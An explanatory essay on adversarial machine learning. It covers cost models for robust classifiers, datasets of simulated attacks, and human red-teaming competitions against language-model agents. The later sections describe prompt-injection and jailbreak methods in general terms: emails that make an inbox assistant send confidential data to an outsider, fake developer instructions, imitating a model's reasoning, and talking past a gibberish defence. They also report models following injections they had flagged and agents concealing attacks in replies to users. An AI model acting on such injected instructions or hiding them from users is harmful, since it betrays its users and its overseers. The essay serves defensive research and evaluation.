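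### When a robust model is worth its price

Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include costs. The designer first estimates what an attack would cost the attacker and what it would bring in. If the cost is high and the return low, the attack is unlikely. The designer then simulates the attack to measure the damage, combines damage with likelihood to get the risk, and compares the risk with the price of a countermeasure. Under this procedure, a successful simulated attack is not enough by itself to justify a defence.

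Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the comparison into a formula. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that developers give up to make it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The two models then cost the same when

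$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=\bigl(c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\bigr)(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the expected loss per input with the ordinary model, and the right side is the expected loss with the robust one. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the condition simplifies to $z=pA$. For example, if a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust replacement is better only if it is more than 94.05% accurate.

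Few robust models come that close. If the loss were 7.6 points, attacks would have to make up 8% of all inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation, in which one robust image classifier was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

But errors rarely do equal harm. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money or a court may recover it, while a fraudster moves it abroad. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same loss of 7.6 points is worth accepting once about one input in 1,150 is an attack.

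Raff and his co-authors still advise most companies against robust models. They point out that the formula above leaves out the cost of robust training. The formula also counts the robust model as resisting attacks that it might not resist, such as the background changes that defeated the digit network. They estimated $p$ and the costs for each type of attack by judgment rather than measurement.

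### Other ways to stop an attack

Companies can often make attacks rarer without changing the model, for example by requiring users to register or adding handwritten rules. They can also retrain the model often, so that new attacks soon stop working. Raff and colleagues reworked eight published cases to see whether such measures would have been enough.

Criminals in China stole people's photographs and used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would. They passed a face-recognition check at a government tax office, sent invoices under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints as a better check. Better still, the office could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key to prove their identity. A model that resisted small pixel changes would probably not have helped, because the criminals presented a convincing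 copy of the right face.

Another case is a spam filter made by Proofpoint, which added data to emails that revealed how the filter worked. Outsiders used this data to build an imitation of the filter, found emails that fooled the imitation, and transferred the attack to the real one. Raff and colleagues think no particular repair was necessary, because other parts of the detection system still worked. This case supports their argument less than the tax office case does, because they rely on Proofpoint's own response to the disclosure.

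They make an exception for Cylance, an antivirus product. Outsiders reverse-engineered it, found pieces of text that it associated with safe programs and added them to malware, which the product then classified as harmless. Anyone can install antivirus software and study it, so the maker can't keep the model away from attackers. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the only real remedies in such cases. Magika was in a similar position because Google had published it. Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for high-risk systems at governments, at banks and at companies whose models other firms build into their products.

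The Cylance attack took little effort and needed no gradients. By 2005, people fighting spam had already described the same trick of adding innocent words to a bad message. The hidden text in Barracuda's emails is another version of it. So even if attackers use only simple methods, some defenders will need a more robust model.

The critics' argument applies better to network intrusion detection, in which software searches traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient attacks as a useful research tool with little practical relevance. Outsiders don't have the detector's weights, usually can't query it, and can't change each measurement freely. For instance, padding the packets in a connection also changes the connection's total size. The practical attacks are simple changes that an intruder makes blindly,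 so resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion and describes attacks as especially impractical when the model changes over time. Both papers cite work by Apruzzese as evidence for the lack of known gradient attacks, so their agreement on that point is not independent evidence.

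### Attacks that nobody would notice

It is hard to verify that attackers don't use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers may use them and that nobody can prove it yet. They write that being certain would require asking the attacker, since a blurred logo looks the same whether the phisher guessed or ran an algorithm.

The lack of reports may also mean that attacks go undetected. Before an attack can appear in the AI Incident Database, someone has to notice it, understand that the target was a model, and make it public. The more successful an attack is, the less likely anyone is to notice it. A journalist who did write about it might use neither of the two search terms. *Position*, a 2024 proposal for a common way to report AI security incidents, states that such incidents "seem not to occur widely", but its purpose is to get people to start collecting them. The keyword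 search is also four years old, and the editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 alone.

The phishing study has a similar gap, since it left out pages that the detector had confidently passed. If a phisher changed a page only until the detector's verdict flipped, the page would probably have been among the uncertain cases, but the study would have missed a page that the phisher kept changing until the detector was confident it was safe.

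Nasr and colleagues add that an attacker can search without gradients. Against Magika, the attacker could try random byte changes, much as Square Attack does with pictures. This is slower than following a gradient, but it belongs to the same family of attacks researchers simulate. So even if no criminal computes gradients, some may still run a search.

The critics' practical advice doesn't depend on the answer. They only need to show that low-effort attacks are common and that defenders have not yet dealt with them, and the 100 phishing pages support this for one detector in one month. The objection matters more for the cost formula, because when a successful attack causes very expensive damage, a robust model can be worth its price even if attacks are so rare that nobody has seen one.

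As a remedy, Raff and colleagues suggest having people check a random sample of all the model's predictions, including the confident ones. A reviewer can recognise a phishing page without knowing how the phisher made it. If reviewers check 1,000 random inputs and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of the total. That would be enough to rule out the robust model if it loses 7.6 points and a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, reviewers would have to check about 3,500 inputs without finding an attack to rule the model out.

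## How datasets of simulated attacks are built and used

A program that recognises phishing pages has to learn from thousands of examples. Real attacks are slow to collect, as the search for 100 disguised phishing pages showed. An attack algorithm can produce a million examples, and the person running it knows which text each one came from, what changed and which model it fooled.

Simulated attacks take effort too, so it makes sense to store and share them. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 800 tries per text. Once one laboratory has done this, others can test their systems on the same inputs within minutes and check one another's results. A system that scores well on stored attacks may still fail against new ones. Researchers also use stored sets for other purposes, mainly to train programs that detect attacks.

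Asthana and colleagues built TCAB for that purpose. They expect many attackers to use the most convenient public tools instead of writing their own, but offer no evidence that real attackers do this. If they are right, a defender can learn to recognise the traces of those tools without preparing for every possible attack. The phishers of 2022 also chose convenient methods, but they used blurring and cropping, which need no attack toolkit.

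### Making 1.5 million attacks

TCAB started from six collections of English text. Three are for sentiment analysis, in which a classifier judges whether a text is positive or negative. These are tweets about climate change, long film reviews from IMDB, and short phrases from film reviews (SST-2). The other three are for detecting abuse. These are Wikipedia discussion-page comments, tweets, and news-site comments.

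Asthana and colleagues trained three classifiers on each collection, one based on each of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The 18 classifiers were between 80% and 97% accurate on unaltered text.

The attacks came from TextAttack and OpenAttack, two free toolkits that implement published methods. Asthana and colleagues chose twelve, counting TextBugger twice because each toolkit has its own version. Several first estimate how much each word matters to the classifier's answer, then try replacements for each word, starting with the most important, until the answer changes. Most methods replace words with similar ones, and others insert, delete or swap characters. Each attack could query the classifier at most 500 times per text.

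Asthana and colleagues attacked only texts that they hadn't used for training and that the classifier classified correctly, since there is no need to attack a text it already misclassifies. In the abuse datasets, they attacked only abusive texts, because few people want to make a harmless post look abusive.

One film review in the set ends with "nevertheless dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". The XLNet classifier rated the review as negative, with 89.2% confidence. After one method changed a single letter, so that "nevertheless" became "neverthelwss", the classifier rated the review as positive, with 95.5% confidence.

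The set includes only the successful attacks, 1,504,607 in total. Asthana and colleagues added 909,987 unaltered texts to give detectors examples of ordinary text. They set aside 60% of the combined data for training, 20% for adjusting a detector's settings and 20% for the final test.

Twelve attack methods used against three classifiers can produce up to 36 altered versions of one review. All of these versions, and the original review if the dataset includes it, go into the same part, such as training or test. Otherwise a detector could be trained on 35 versions and tested on the last, which it might classify correctly because it had memorized the review.

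### Detecting an attack and naming the method

The simplest task is to decide whether someone has altered a text. Asthana and colleagues trained a detector that uses BERT's representation of the text, surface features such as odd capital letters, the probability a language model assigns to the wording, and the internal state of the target classifier as it processes the text. The detector was 91.7% accurate on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

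In a harder task, the detector must name the attack method. The twelve possible answers are "unaltered" and eleven methods, with the two versions of TextBugger counted as one. The detector was right 66.7% of the time, against about 8% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 49% for attacks on the BERT classifier for Wikipedia comments to 80% for attacks on the RoBERTa classifier for climate tweets.

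These averages give each answer equal weight, but on a real platform attacks are likely to be rare. Suppose one post in 100 is an attack, and the detector correctly classifies 91.7% of attacks and the same share of ordinary posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 92 of the 100 attacks and 822 of the 9,900 ordinary posts, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

Identifying the attack method could help a platform trace an attacker. If hundreds of accounts post texts with traces of the same unusual tool, the same people may be running them. Asthana and colleagues propose three more tasks but report no results for them. The first is to locate the altered words, which would let a defender repair the text. The second is to identify the model the attacker practised on, since an attack on RoBERTa may change a text differently from an attack on XLNet. The third is to identify the type of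 method, such as whether it needs full access to the model and whether it changes whole words or single characters.

None of these tasks measures robustness. A detector may flag the review with "neverthelwss" while the classifier still rates it as positive, and improving the detector doesn't make the classifier less fragile. A platform can combine the two by holding back every flagged post, but its protection then depends on the detector, which an attacker can also try to fool. The detector's list of methods is also fixed, so if an attacker uses a method that isn't on it, the detector can only label the text "unaltered" or name the wrong method.

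### When the meaning changes too

Some attacks change a text's correct label, such as one that turned "dissatisfied" into "satisfied" in the same film review. To find out how often this happens, Asthana and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 5,581 of the altered texts. Five workers rated each text from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive, or strongly toxic for the abuse collections). Abusive and positive texts counted as keeping their label if the median rating was above 3, and negative texts if it was below 3.

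By this rule, 81% of the abuse attacks kept their label, but only about half of the sentiment attacks did. A plausible reason is that changing one word can reverse the sentiment of a film review, while an abusive comment often contains several insults and remains abusive if one of them changes. The rule may also count some labels as changed when the attack only made the text confusing, since a median of exactly 3 fails the test for most labels. The workers rated only altered texts, so it is unclear how often they would have disagreed with the labels of the unaltered ones.

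Of the texts the workers rated, 67.6% kept their label. The share in all of TCAB is probably lower, because the workers rated roughly equal numbers of texts from most of the collections, while about three quarters of the attacks in TCAB are on sentiment texts. Weighting each collection by its size gives about 57%.

Altered texts whose meaning has changed can still be used to train a detector, which only has to recognize that a text was altered. But they would ruin a robustness test, because the dataset keeps the original labels. A classifier that always agreed with the human raters would score only about 50% on the rated sentiment attacks.

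Adversarial GLUE, a 2021 benchmark for measuring robustness, deals with this by having people verify its attacks. According to Asthana and colleagues, it contains 5,000 verified attacks, made by applying 14 attack methods to a standard group of language tasks. That is about 360 per method, which is enough for a test but few for training a detector. The ratings for 5,581 texts cost about $3,200, or 57 cents each, so checking all 1.5 million texts in TCAB at that price would cost about $860,000.

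### What selection does to a score

TCAB can't show which target model is the most robust, because each one scores 0% on the attacks made for it. But Asthana and colleagues counted the failed attempts before discarding them, so the models can be compared by how often attacks succeeded. The success rate was 61% against XLNet, 63% against BERT and 66% against RoBERTa.

Keeping only successes also changes which texts are in the set. All twelve methods often succeeded on the same news-site comment, but more than three rarely succeeded on the same IMDB review. A text on which every method succeeded can therefore appear twelve times among the attacks on one target model, while a text on which every method failed doesn't appear among them. As a result, TCAB mostly tests a new classifier on texts that were easy to attack when earlier classifiers were the targets.

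The number of attacks from each method matters as well. If method $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the set, and a model fails on a share $r_k$ of that method's attacks, its overall failure rate is

$$R_{\text{stored}}=\sum_k w_k\,r_k$$

The weights $w_k$ depend on how often the makers ran each method, as the SST-2 figures for four of the methods in TCAB show. Dividing the number of successes by the success rate gives the approximate number of attempts.

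| Method | Success rate | Attacks in the set | Approximate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94% | 5,500 | 5,900 |
| DeepWordBug | 79% | 74,100 | 94,000 |
| BAE | 68% | 4,000 | 5,900 |
| Pruthi | 59% | 55,900 | 95,000 |

TextFooler was the most successful method on these texts, but the set contains ten times as many attacks from Pruthi as from TextFooler, because Asthana and colleagues tried Pruthi on about 16 times as many texts. A model's average over these attacks would mostly reflect how it handles DeepWordBug and Pruthi. The detector's accuracy doesn't have this problem because it weights each method equally.

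Researchers sometimes choose in advance what share of the attacks in a dataset have already succeeded. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested a defence against jailbreaks on 1,500 stored prompts for each of three models. The prompts were chosen so that 60% had already worked on that model, which made the success rate without the defence 60% for all three. This fixed share is suitable for measuring the effect of the defence, which cut the success rate to between 9% and 24%. But the shared 60% rate doesn't mean the models are equally vulnerable, since in another experiment in the paper the average success rate of such attacks was about 2% on one of these models and 35% on another.

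Dataset builders may also leave out whole attack methods. Colombo and colleagues built STAKEOUT, a dataset for testing detectors, from nine attack methods, three collections of text and two types of classifier. They had tried other attacks but left them out because the methods crashed or rarely fooled the classifiers. Leaving out weak attacks saves effort, but it may make detectors look better, because they found that the most effective attacks were easier to detect.

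### Where the unaltered inputs come from

A detector's score also depends on the ordinary inputs in the set. For STAKEOUT, Colombo and colleagues divided each collection's test texts into two groups. They attacked the texts in one group, kept the successful attacks, and took the unaltered examples from the other group. They repeated this with ten different random selections.

Their own detector flags texts whose internal representations in the classifier lie unusually far from those of its training texts. It doesn't learn from attacks. When they set it to catch 90% of attacks, it also flagged 29% of unaltered texts on average for RoBERTa and 32% for BERT. On SST-2, this false-alarm rate ranged from under 10% for one attack method to over 70% for another.

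Changing only the random selection could also shift the false-alarm rate by more than 30 percentage points for two of the methods on the IMDB reviews. A detector could therefore look good or bad by chance if a researcher reported results from only one selection.

Random selection at least draws both groups from the same source. If the attacks come from a forum and the ordinary texts from an encyclopedia, a detector can score well by learning to recognise forum posts. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this problem. It is a dataset for testing detectors of prompt injection aimed at web agents, which are AI systems that browse websites and act for a user. It matches 991 malicious texts from published attacks with 2,707 harmless texts of the same types, so malicious comments are compared with ordinary comments, and malicious emails with ordinary emails. The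 dataset also contains images, some from another attack that works through pixels alone.

The remaining mismatch was that different programs had written the malicious and harmless image captions, so a detector might have told them apart by style. Liu, Wang and colleagues used the program that wrote the malicious captions to recaption the harmless images, and the detectors still flagged none of them.

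The best single text detector in the test, which asks the language model GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction, caught 28% of the malicious texts. For two of the attacks, it caught more than 90% of the explicit instructions hidden in a page's text. It caught none of the 390 texts, out of 991, that contain no explicit instruction, all of which come from two attacks. Weighting the eight groups of malicious text equally would raise its average from 28% to 43%. Neither average estimates how many attacks it would catch in use, because the mix of attacks comes from research papers and not from the web.

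The set also lets researchers test the idea behind TCAB, that a defender can learn the traces of known attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a simple detector on malicious posts from a single attack. It caught 90% of that attack's other posts but none from any other attack.

False alarms depend on the unit that researchers count. In this set, a combination of all the text detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments. But a web page in that part of the set contains 6.717 comments on average, and a single false alarm would make an agent leave the page. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless pages that it flags is

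$$1-(1-0.0248)^{6.717}\approx 0.155$$

or 15.5%. A false-alarm rate that looks harmless for comments would make an agent abandon almost one page in six.

### An attacked page and its clean copy

Matching by type still leaves differences between individual pages. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes these by pairing each attacked page with a copy that lacks only the injection. Of its 38,675 pairs, 32,187 use injections from real websites, and the rest use injections from an earlier set. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, argue that scores on synthetic injections may not carry over to everyday use, because those injections may differ from the ones on real sites.

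The dataset comes from pages that a browser agent in regular use read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier and a list of suspicious phrases picked out 1.15 million candidates. After duplicates were removed, three language models each answered twice whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. Pages with at least four yes answers out of six were kept, which left 58,036.

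They then had a language model rewrite each page to remove names and other private details, after which they put the original injection back unchanged. They also converted every page into several formats, including plain text and a screenshot, and checked that the injection was present in each. After these and other checks, 32,187 of the pairs from real websites remained.

The pages around the injections are thus partly artificial, although the injections are real. The selection has the same gap as the phishing study, because it excludes injections that both the classifier and the phrase list missed, as well as those that the three models failed to recognise. One of the three, GPT-5.5, was also among the models that Chen and colleagues later tested as detectors, so the set may favour it by leaving out injections it tends to miss.

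The clean copies made false alarms easy to see. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the models that received instructions but no extra training, yet it flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. GPT-5.5 flagged 19% to 21%. In WAInjectBench, the detector based on GPT-4o flagged only about 0.1% of harmless texts. Counting pages instead of texts explains little of this gap, since 0.1% per text would still be under 1% per page. The models, instructions and pages all differed, so the two results can't show which difference caused the gap.

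Chen and colleagues also used 29,500 of the pairs to train a small detector of their own. Let $x^+$ be an attacked page, $x^-$ its clean copy, and $f$ the detector's score, which should be high for attacks. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x^+),1\bigr)+\ell\bigl(f(x^-),0\bigr)\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathrm{softplus}\bigl(m-f(x^+)+f(x^-)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss for each page separately. The softplus term is close to zero when the attacked page scores well over $m$ points higher than its copy, and it grows as the gap shrinks. $\lambda$ is the weight on this term. Both pages have the same topic and layout, so the detector can only widen the gap by using the injection.

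The resulting detector flagged between 1% and 7% of clean pages, depending on the text format, and scored better overall than every model that received only instructions. But unlike those models, it had trained on pages from the same process as the test pages, including the same rewriting, so its advantage could be smaller on pages from elsewhere.

BrowseSafe++ also shows that a model can detect an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages, and separately asked them whether those pages contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the other test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. Detection scores are therefore a poor substitute for testing how a model behaves during a task.

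### Sets that researchers can make again

A stored dataset supports only the analyses its makers planned for. TCAB comes with the code that produced it, so others can add new attack methods and classifiers. Such code is especially useful for attacks on cameras, because collecting new examples by hand is slow.

APRICOT, a dataset from 2020, contains photographs of printed patches designed to confuse programs that recognise objects. A researcher who wants to see a patch in the rain has to take another photograph. Pasting a patch into an existing image by computer is quicker, but it leaves out the shadows, glare and blur that would affect a real one, so the image is an unrealistic test of defences that look for patches.

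*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool built on the driving simulator CARLA. The tool applies an attacker's pattern to an object in the simulated street, and the simulator draws the pattern with the same light, weather and camera effects as everything around it. The tool labels every object automatically and can record depth and radar data as well as colour images.

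In a simulation, a researcher can also change one condition and keep the rest the same. In one example, a patch on a wall confused a program that tracks pedestrians. A defence masked everything in the background, including the patch, and worked well with a fixed camera. When Liu, Singh and colleagues made the camera move slightly, the defence largely failed. They show this in a few pictures but don't measure how often it happens. The same test on a real street would have required filming the whole scene again.

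CARLA only approximates real streets, so a patch that works in the simulator may fail in print, for instance if a printer can't reproduce its colours. Simulation is better for finding conditions in which a defence breaks than for estimating how often it would break on the road.

### What the documentation should state

The simulator's settings file and random seed let another researcher reproduce the data. Most datasets need a written description instead. Asthana and colleagues provide one for TCAB by answering a published list of questions about datasets. They give the dates of the work, record the method and query limit for each attack, and warn that some attacks change the true label. But they answer "No" when asked whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for. A better answer would have at least warned against using TCAB to compare the robustness of its three target models.

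The documentation of any set of attacks should state:

- who or what made the attacks, when, and against which versions of which models
- what the attacker could see and change, and how many queries each attack could use
- how many attempts the makers ran with each method, how many succeeded, and which attempts or methods they left out
- who checked that the altered inputs kept their labels, on how large a sample and by what rule
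- where the unaltered inputs came from, and how they differ from the attacked ones
- which related inputs stay together when the set is divided for training and testing
- whether the share of attacks reflects real traffic or the makers' choice
- which uses the set is unsuitable for

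## The case for inviting people to attack

When researchers find a phishing page with a blurred logo, they can't tell which earlier versions failed, which detector the phisher was trying to fool or how long it took. An algorithm can record every step of an attack, but it tries only the kinds of change its authors programmed. Some researchers therefore invite people to attack AI systems through competitions, online games or paid red teaming. They hope to combine the inventiveness of real attackers with a known target, a known goal and a log of every failure.

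### People and algorithms against the same defences

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison made at the data company Scale AI. Experienced red-teamers tried 240 harmful requests from a standard benchmark on language models with four different defences. Each red-teamer had 30 minutes per request to get a harmful answer through an ordinary chat window. A second person could start from scratch after a partial success, and a third could do so if a reviewer rejected the result.

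The researchers also ran six attack algorithms against three of the defences. People got harmful answers to 52%, 75% and 88% of the requests. The algorithms got them for 8%, 10% and 68%, even though a request counted as a success if any of the six worked. Comparable algorithms had a 0% success rate against the fourth defence, Cygnet, in its designers' own tests, which may have used different settings. People succeeded against Cygnet on 70% of the requests.

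The red-teamers' comments describe how they got around one defence, which made the model break into gibberish when it used certain words. They found out which words these were and taught the model harmless substitutes, in a kind of conversation that none of the six algorithms could hold.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the algorithms had to succeed with a single message, while 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. An algorithm that could hold a conversation might have narrowed the gap, and Li and colleagues left out one such attack because its code was not yet available. People also cost far more than algorithms. However, two of the algorithms had full access to the model, which the people lacked. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison.

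The study is also two years old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators now use trained attack models on the newest systems, though it also cites 2025 work in which human red-teamers got past recently proposed defences.

The red-teamers from Scale AI found it harder to recover biology knowledge that a training method was meant to remove from a model. They rarely succeeded within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues lifted the time limit. The red-teamers' success rate still fell below the rates for the four defences, although the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison. The red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity, and an exercise can draw only on the skills of the people who take part.

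### Games with a simple rule

Early exercises used goals so simple that a program could check them. In the HackAPrompt competition, the entrant's text went into a fixed prompt, such as one asking a model to translate the text into Spanish. The entrant won by making the model output a set phrase or a hidden key instead. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts for the competition's ten challenges. It describes the weaknesses these prompts exposed as systemic.

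In Tensor Trust, an online game from the same year, players write a defence for their own account and try to break into other players' accounts. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that many of the attacks also worked on models the game did not use. Strategies from the game also helped attack real applications that had little in common with it, so a toy task can uncover weaknesses in real systems.

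But the players did not all invent their attacks independently. *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a later analysis of the game, explains that players could read the text and outcome of every attack on their own account. The designers expected them to reuse the ones that had worked. A thousand similar attacks in the log may therefore derive from one player's idea. In addition, 78% of the attacks on other players targeted one early model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the data mostly show what people tried against that model.

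Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera, asks players to make a model reveal a password. Entering the correct password proves that the attack worked, so nobody has to judge the model's answers. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used the game for a randomised experiment in late 2024. They randomly assigned each player to one of three models and one of three applications, and shuffled the order of the three middle levels, which each had a different defence.

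Real attackers choose their targets, so a system may look weak only because skilled attackers prefer it. Random assignment avoids this problem, and in Gandalf, players couldn't choose their model. The hardest level combined several defences. Everyone who tried it had beaten all the earlier levels, but only between 2.9% and 6.4% succeeded, depending on the application. When the researchers replayed the last prompt of each session against the three middle defences, only 14.5% of the prompts were blocked by all three. The defences caught different attacks, which helps to explain why the combination was so much harder to beat.

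### How a competition becomes a dataset

A password game tests a very narrow skill. LLMail-Inject, organised mostly by people at Microsoft, sets a task closer to a real crime. Entrants write an email to someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise their inbox, trying to make the assistant send a certain message to an outside address without the user's permission. At the last of four levels, this message must contain a confidential figure from another email.

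Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, counted an attempt as successful only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence failed to flag it, and the assistant sent the right content to the right address. A program checked each step, so the log shows where every attempt failed. In the first phase, entrants submitted about 371,000 emails:

| Step | Emails that got this far |
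|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 362,000 |
| The defence did not flag it | 180,000 |
| The assistant tried to send a message | 7,200 |
| The address was right | 6,100 |
| The content was right too | 3,000 |

Under 1% of the emails succeeded at every step. The organisers also recorded what the assistant would have done with the emails that the defences caught. It would have sent a message in 19% of these cases, compared with 4% for the emails that got through. Data on successful attacks alone would not have shown that entrants who disguised an instruction well enough to fool the defences often made it too weak to influence the assistant.

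The organisers told entrants how each defence worked and gave them feedback on each step, but did not show them the assistant's reply, its instructions or the exact name of the tool that sends messages. They added a random suffix to the tool's name to stop entrants from finding it by brute force.

The wording of the invitation may matter too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions differed in thirteen ways, such as their length and how precisely they named a risk. They rewrote instructions from five human exercises and gave them to a language model acting as the attacker. Instructions with examples led to more successful attacks, while those that defined the harm explicitly led to fewer. These results may not hold for human red-teamers.

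**Incentives.** LLMail-Inject gave prizes for solving levels early and for solving difficult ones, and did not penalise failures. Paid exercises can combine a wage with a bonus. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which presents a dataset for training models to rank instructions by their source, describes a test with 127 remote workers in the United States. They received base pay and could earn bounties for successful attacks, usually from a pot of $510 for each combination of system and task type. Against GPT-5-Mini, they made about 33 attempts per task and succeeded on 36% of the tasks, but only 1.5% of the attempts succeeded.

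**Counting failures.** A success rate per attempt depends on where people spend their time. If teams practise on one level and take the finished attack to the next, the first level looks harder than it is. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report a *team success rate*:

$$\mathrm{TSR}=\frac{\text{teams that solved the level}}{\text{teams that attempted it}}$$

On the fourth level, with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model that screened emails for attacks, and 17% beat all the defences together. Teams that succeeded had first failed an average of 89 times against text classifiers and 506 times against the screening model. Both averages leave out the teams that gave up, so they understate the work an attacker should expect.

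The 461,640 submissions from both phases of LLMail-Inject contain 208,095 different texts. Exact copies are easy to remove. Dziemian and colleagues did so in a later competition with MD5, a function that turns each text into a short code. Identical texts get the same code, but changing one comma changes the code, so near copies stay in. For the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers blocked earlier attacks and their paraphrases, which forced entrants to find new ones. They also suggest keeping each team's attacks together when splitting the data into training and test sets, much as TCAB does with versions of the same text.

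Entrants in LLMail-Inject knew that their submissions would become public, and the organisers released all of them under anonymous team numbers. Before releasing their data, Pfister and colleagues removed prompts that contained personal information. Their licence forbids attacks on systems without the owner's consent. Li and colleagues took legal advice and removed many requests about biological, chemical and computer security. They then published 537 conversations in which the attack succeeded, leaving out the model's answers.

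A full release lets others check the results, but it also gives attackers material. Abdelnabi and colleagues showed its value for defenders by replaying stored attacks on other models. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, had failed on less than 5% of attacks in existing benchmarks, which mostly use fixed templates, but it failed on 32% of the attacks from LLMail-Inject. The tasks also differed, so human authorship may not explain the whole gap.

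### Competitions against AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader competition, which the company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Entrants attacked 22 language models in 44 invented workplaces, where the models could use simulated tools. For example, entrants tried to get a model acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records, and one acting as a pharmaceutical sales agent to sell insulin at ten times the legal maximum price. Prizes totalled $171,800. An automated judge decided whether an attack had worked, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

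Every model failed on every type of target behaviour. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Common methods included fake instructions from the developer, text that imitated the model's own reasoning, and claims that a new session had begun. More capable models were not consistently more robust.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a successor competition with three kinds of agents, which used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Entrants attacked by prompt injection, and an attack succeeded only if the agent also concealed it in its final reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

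| Exercise | People | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf experiment | 15,448 | 279,675 | 2.9% to 6.4% of players who tried the hardest level |
| LLMail-Inject | 839 | 461,640 | Under 1% of attempts in the first phase |
| 2025 agent competition | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 |
| Successor from Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 |

Anyone comparing two competitions needs to know what the organisers counted. The last two rows give nearly the same success rate per attempt, 3.4% and 3.2%, but Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7% because they divide by sessions, which can contain many attempts. In the successor, entrants could try an attack and see the result before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of these submissions succeeded.

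Even models in the same competition don't always face equal conditions. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the 2025 event, when entrants had already refined their attacks on other models, so the measured success rate of attacks on o3 may be too high. In the successor competition, each entrant saw the models under random names, which made it harder to concentrate on a famous one. Most models there faced between 130 and 160 attackers, but a few skilled people still had a disproportionate influence on the results.

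The successor has become a regular event. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026. New rounds can use current models, which a stored set of old attacks could not have been designed for.

### What a query costs

Organisers can log queries automatically, and researchers usually use query counts to measure how much effort an attack takes. The 2021 phishing competition shows how misleading this can be. Entrants had to get phishing pages past detectors that they couldn't look inside, using as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues have published the submissions and the data behind their analysis.

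Counted in queries, the winning attack was about half as expensive. But a query count leaves out the time people spend thinking. Let $q$ be the number of queries and $h$ the hours of work, with costs $c$ per query and $w$ per hour. The attack then costs

$$C=cq+wh$$

Suppose the winners worked ten hours longer than the third-placed team, and an hour of their time is worth $50. They then spent an extra $500 on labour to save 288 queries, so their attack was cheaper overall only if a query cost more than about $1.74. A query might cost that much if it risks exposing a stolen account, but almost nothing if the attacker has a private copy of the detector.

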